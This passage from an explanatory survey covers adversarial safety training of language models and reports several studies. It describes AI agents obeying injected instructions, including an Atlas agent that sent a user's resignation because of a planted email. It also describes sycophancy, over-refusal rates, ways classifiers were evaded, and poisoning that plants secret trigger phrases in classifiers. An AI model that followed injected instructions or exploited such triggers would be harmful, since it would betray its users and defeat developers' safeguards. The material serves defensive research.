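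Zhang and colleagues used the method to make Qwen2.5-7B less sycophantic, meaning less willing to agree with users who are wrong. The trained model failed on 5.3% of the prompts from held-out hypotheses. On a sycophancy test from other researchers, training lowered the model's sycophancy rate from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the gap between 5.3% and 42.0% suggests that holding out whole families is not an adequate test of generalization when the same agent invents all of them.

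The team also tried a simpler recipe that resembles much offline red-teaming. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that produced the worst responses, rewrote those responses and trained on the result. The trained model still failed on 12.7% of prompts from held-out families when attacks combined several jailbreak techniques; the goal was under 5%. Zhang and colleagues think the recipe fell short because its prompts did not adapt to the target and its mix of harmful and harmless data stayed fixed.

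Other agents can choose the training method as well as the data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested such agents on ten kinds of failure. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving general ability. Anthropic notes that the team did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who does safety training early should repeat the tests at the end of training.

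### Mixing safety data with everything else

Data-mixing settings chosen for one model can seriously damage another. When Zhang and colleagues reused their Qwen settings, with 15% general data, on Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. Most questions have ten options, so 12% is little better than guessing. The agent avoided this by raising the share of general data to 85%, but the sycophancy rate then fell by only about two percentage points. The team recommends including safety data in the main post-training mixture instead of applying it afterwards as a patch.

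*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that adding WildJailbreak to Tulu2Mix, a general dataset, produced an 85.1% relative improvement on HarmBench over the original Tulu2Mix. The original already contained some safety data.

### Repairing the reward model first

Training on a red-team prompt can make a harmful response more likely if the reward model scores it above a safe one. Suppose the assistant writes four responses to the address prompt, two that politely disclose the address and two that refuse. A reward model that gives more weight to politeness than to privacy scores the disclosures 8 points each and the refusals 5. The average is 6.5, so an update that compares each response with the average makes the disclosures more probable.

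*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests both the main model and the reward model on every attack. An attacker model writes a prompt, a harmful response and a safe response. The reward model scores the two responses, and a judge scores the main model's own answer to the prompt. The results determine which model to repair.

| Main model | Reward model | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers safely | Gives a harmful response a high score | The reward model |
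| Answers harmfully | Gives harmful content a low score | The main model |
| Answers harmfully | Gives harmful content a high score | Both, starting with the reward model |

The team trains the reward model on the cases it got wrong, then uses it to train the main model by reinforcement learning. They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter main model with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. With 4,000 red-team samples, the share of safe responses on HarmBench rose from 75% to 95%. With 3,000 prompts, but without training the reward model on its errors, the share reached only 86%. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 samples, so the difference in data size does not explain the gap.

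These runs also included general data and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Without the general data, the main model scored 51% instead of 56% on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Without the harmless prompts, it wrongly refused 19% of XSTest's harmless requests instead of 10%.

When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a failure had fallen from 63.5% to 4.3%. This is a better test than replaying old prompts, but the attacks still came from the same taxonomy and were single text messages. The team expects that removing the remaining failures, many of which are ambiguous, would sharply increase over-refusal.

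### Attacking the trained model again

Google's experience with Gemini shows how misleading old attacks can be. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes training Gemini to resist prompt injection. Google built the data in three steps:

1. A model wrote varied conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to fictitious private information.
2. Three automated attack methods searched for hidden instructions that made Gemini leak the information. Another model used the successful ones as examples to write many thousands more.
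3. Gemini answered again with a warning not to reveal private information. Google kept the responses that ignored the attack and still completed the user's task, then trained on them.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that exploited an email tool. It reserved a calendar tool for testing. Google then used the three methods to search for new attacks against the trained model. The table shows each method's best success rate.

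| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points. Beam search, which adds random-looking text, almost stopped working. The other two methods write in ordinary language, and one of them still succeeded nearly every time with the held-out tool.

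Google had also run 1,799 older prompts, containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 and tools that were absent from the new model's safety training. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and Google says it would have overestimated the model's robustness if it had stopped testing there. The new searches used the same three methods that had supplied the seeds for the training data, so a wholly new method might succeed more often. The comparison also involves two different models, and Google suspects that Gemini 2.5 was easier to attack in ordinary language because it is better at following instructions.

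### Responding after release

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that continues after release. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send messages for its user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to hijack the agent. Before choosing an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

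In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed the instructions in the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context, and can imitate attacks seen in real use. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it is good evidence that a company uses this process but weak evidence of how well it works. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and experts cited in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, call the risks "a feature not a bug".

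When attackers are already using a new technique, a developer may not have time to retrain the main model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method, which is to train a separate classifier that checks prompts. Another model takes an observed attack, works out its strategy and applies it to other harmful requests. The team made 1,000 attempts to generate these variants for each of six strategies, then trained the classifier on the variants and on harmless prompts.

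With one observed example per strategy, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies. These results come from older models, but they show that one good example can be enough to make a useful dataset. Generating more variants helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them usually helped less.

The method assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack after it happens. That may be good enough for offensive jokes, which do limited damage before the classifier learns to block them, but it is much less reassuring for catastrophic misuse, where one successful attack could cause the harm.

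### Training classifiers on the same data

Red-team data can also train permanent classifiers before attackers reveal their methods. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) started from written lists of harmful and harmless content. The lists for chemical weapons, for example, classed purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. A model without the usual safety training wrote prompts and responses for both lists. The team then translated, paraphrased and disguised this text, and added attacks from automated red teaming. One classifier learned to check prompts, and another learned to check responses as the main model writes them.

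The team invited people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that could get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. About 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

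A later version of the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. To test it, the team generated 5,681 attacks using techniques not used in the training data augmentation. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the main model with its safety training alone and under 5% of the time with the classifiers added. However, the team had tuned the thresholds on its own attack dataset, and no people had red-teamed this version.

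Further testing found that attackers could get past the classifiers by scattering a harmful request through a longer prompt or by having the model disguise its response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that reads the prompt and response together. To reduce computation, they used much of the same training data to build a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The combined system refused only 0.05% of production traffic.

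In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk weakness, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions. The team's version of the older system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one weakness or none about 12% of the time, so the lower count is encouraging but could be partly luck. The evidence for the large savings in computation is much stronger.

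### What a clean test can prove

The best possible result of a renewed attack is that nothing works. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Rates that would allow a perfect score less than 5% of the time are too high to be plausible, which gives the upper bound

$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take three million tests with no failures. It makes sense to choose the acceptable rate before testing, because it determines how many tests the developer must run before deciding on release.

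Smaller tests can still show large improvements. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares a Korean language model with its predecessor on 224 adversarial prompts, most of them conversations of several turns. Without extended reasoning, the new model had an attack success rate of 12.1%, compared with 59.4% for its predecessor. That difference is far too large to be chance. But a test of this size could not rule out a true failure rate as high as 1.3% on such prompts, even if the new model had passed every test.

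The bound is weaker when the tests are similar to one another. Suppose the 3,000 prompts come from 60 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template. The correction Kaur uses reduces them to the equivalent of about 508 independent prompts, which raises the bound to 0.6%. A judge that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it detects only 65% of them, 3,000 apparent passes from independent tests give a bound of 0.15%. The test gives no bound for any kind of failure that the judge never recognises.

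The largest limitation is that the calculation covers only the distribution from which the developer drew the tests. Gemini 2.5 resisted 82% of the old attacks, but the new one succeeded 94.6% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same problem with an earlier version of their classifiers. In 569,000 attempts, participants in the team's bounty programme found no attack that drew detailed answers to every target question. Experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Training on the test's scenarios also makes the test unreliable as evidence about other situations, as in the honeypot experiments of Kutasov and colleagues.

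A failure rate of 0.1% may also be too high. Ten million adversarial requests would then cause 10,000 failures, and an attacker who made 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What the other layers must do

In a safety-critical system, other protections have to limit the damage from failures that the training data missed. Google tested one such protection against the calendar attack that had defeated Gemini 2.5. It added a warning not to reveal private information after the material the agent had retrieved, and the attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same kind of warning, the rate was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. Combining adversarial training with the warning worked best, but most of the protection in this test came from the warning. The warning could also stop users from sharing their own information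 when they want to.

Multiplying failure rates can make such layers seem safer than they are. If an attack gets past the model once in 100 attempts and past a classifier once in 100, it will get past both once in 10,000 attempts only if their failures are independent. An attacker can look for prompts that defeat both, and a developer who trains both on the same red-team data may leave the same gap in each. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier made less similar errors than two external classifiers did, so using a different kind of classifier helps, but it doesn't make up for a harm that was left out of the data.

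The most dependable protections for the customer database would work even if nobody recognised the attack. The database can check the logged-in user's permissions and limit how many records anyone retrieves in an hour. A user who falsely claimed to be an official would then be unable to get records through the assistant that they have no right to see. A browser agent needs much broader access, which makes such limits harder to set. OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of websites when possible and carefully check any request to confirm an important action.

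The software connecting the layers also needs testing. One apparently successful attack in Sharma and colleagues' competition came from an error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had detected harmful content.

### The hazards of storing attack data

A collection of successful attacks is also useful to attackers. Prompts that no longer work on the newest model may still work on older models or other companies' models. Preference pairs can be more dangerous than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rows because the rejected response may contain the harmful information. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer can store rejected responses on a separate system that few people can use, or train on the good responses alone. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of their paper for security reasons.

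Someone who can change the data can damage the models that train on it. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali et al., 2026) shows that mislabelled examples can teach a classifier to ignore harmful content whenever a secret phrase is present. About 32 examples were enough, whether the dataset had 8,000 rows or 33,000. With 32 examples added to Anthropic's internal classifier data, the phrase worked on 67 of 100 harmful prompts, and with 128 it worked on all 100. Anthropic and its partners had found a similar pattern in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of very different sizes.

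Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem, because the poisoned version of the internal classifier resisted other attacks almost as well as the clean one, and a red-teamer has no reason to guess the phrase. Checking a sample of the data is also unreliable. If 32 of 33,000 rows are bad, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has only about a 38% chance of seeing one, and might not notice what is wrong with it. Bowers and colleagues suggest restricting access to the data. An automated check of every row and a record of every change would probably help too, though they did not test these.

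Data from real attacks carries a further risk because the attackers who write it can poison it. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of the attacks collected for rapid response made a classifier block nearly all harmless questions in a chosen format.

Attack data can also leak into the developer's own tests. The research institute Ai2 tested its *Olmo 3* (2025) models during development on several safety sets, including the test portion of WildJailbreak. A developer who trains on WildJailbreak's public portion and then uses this test measures performance on prompts from the same pipeline, even if no prompt appears in both. Tuning can cause a milder version of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on attacks from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. But when they combined the probe with a classifier, they chose the weights that gave the best result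 on the same test set. Equal weights worked almost as well, so the effect was probably small.

A developer can prevent much of this leakage by assigning each attack family and each red-teamer to either the training set or the test set before anyone generates variants. Every paraphrase and translation then stays in the same set as the attack it came from.
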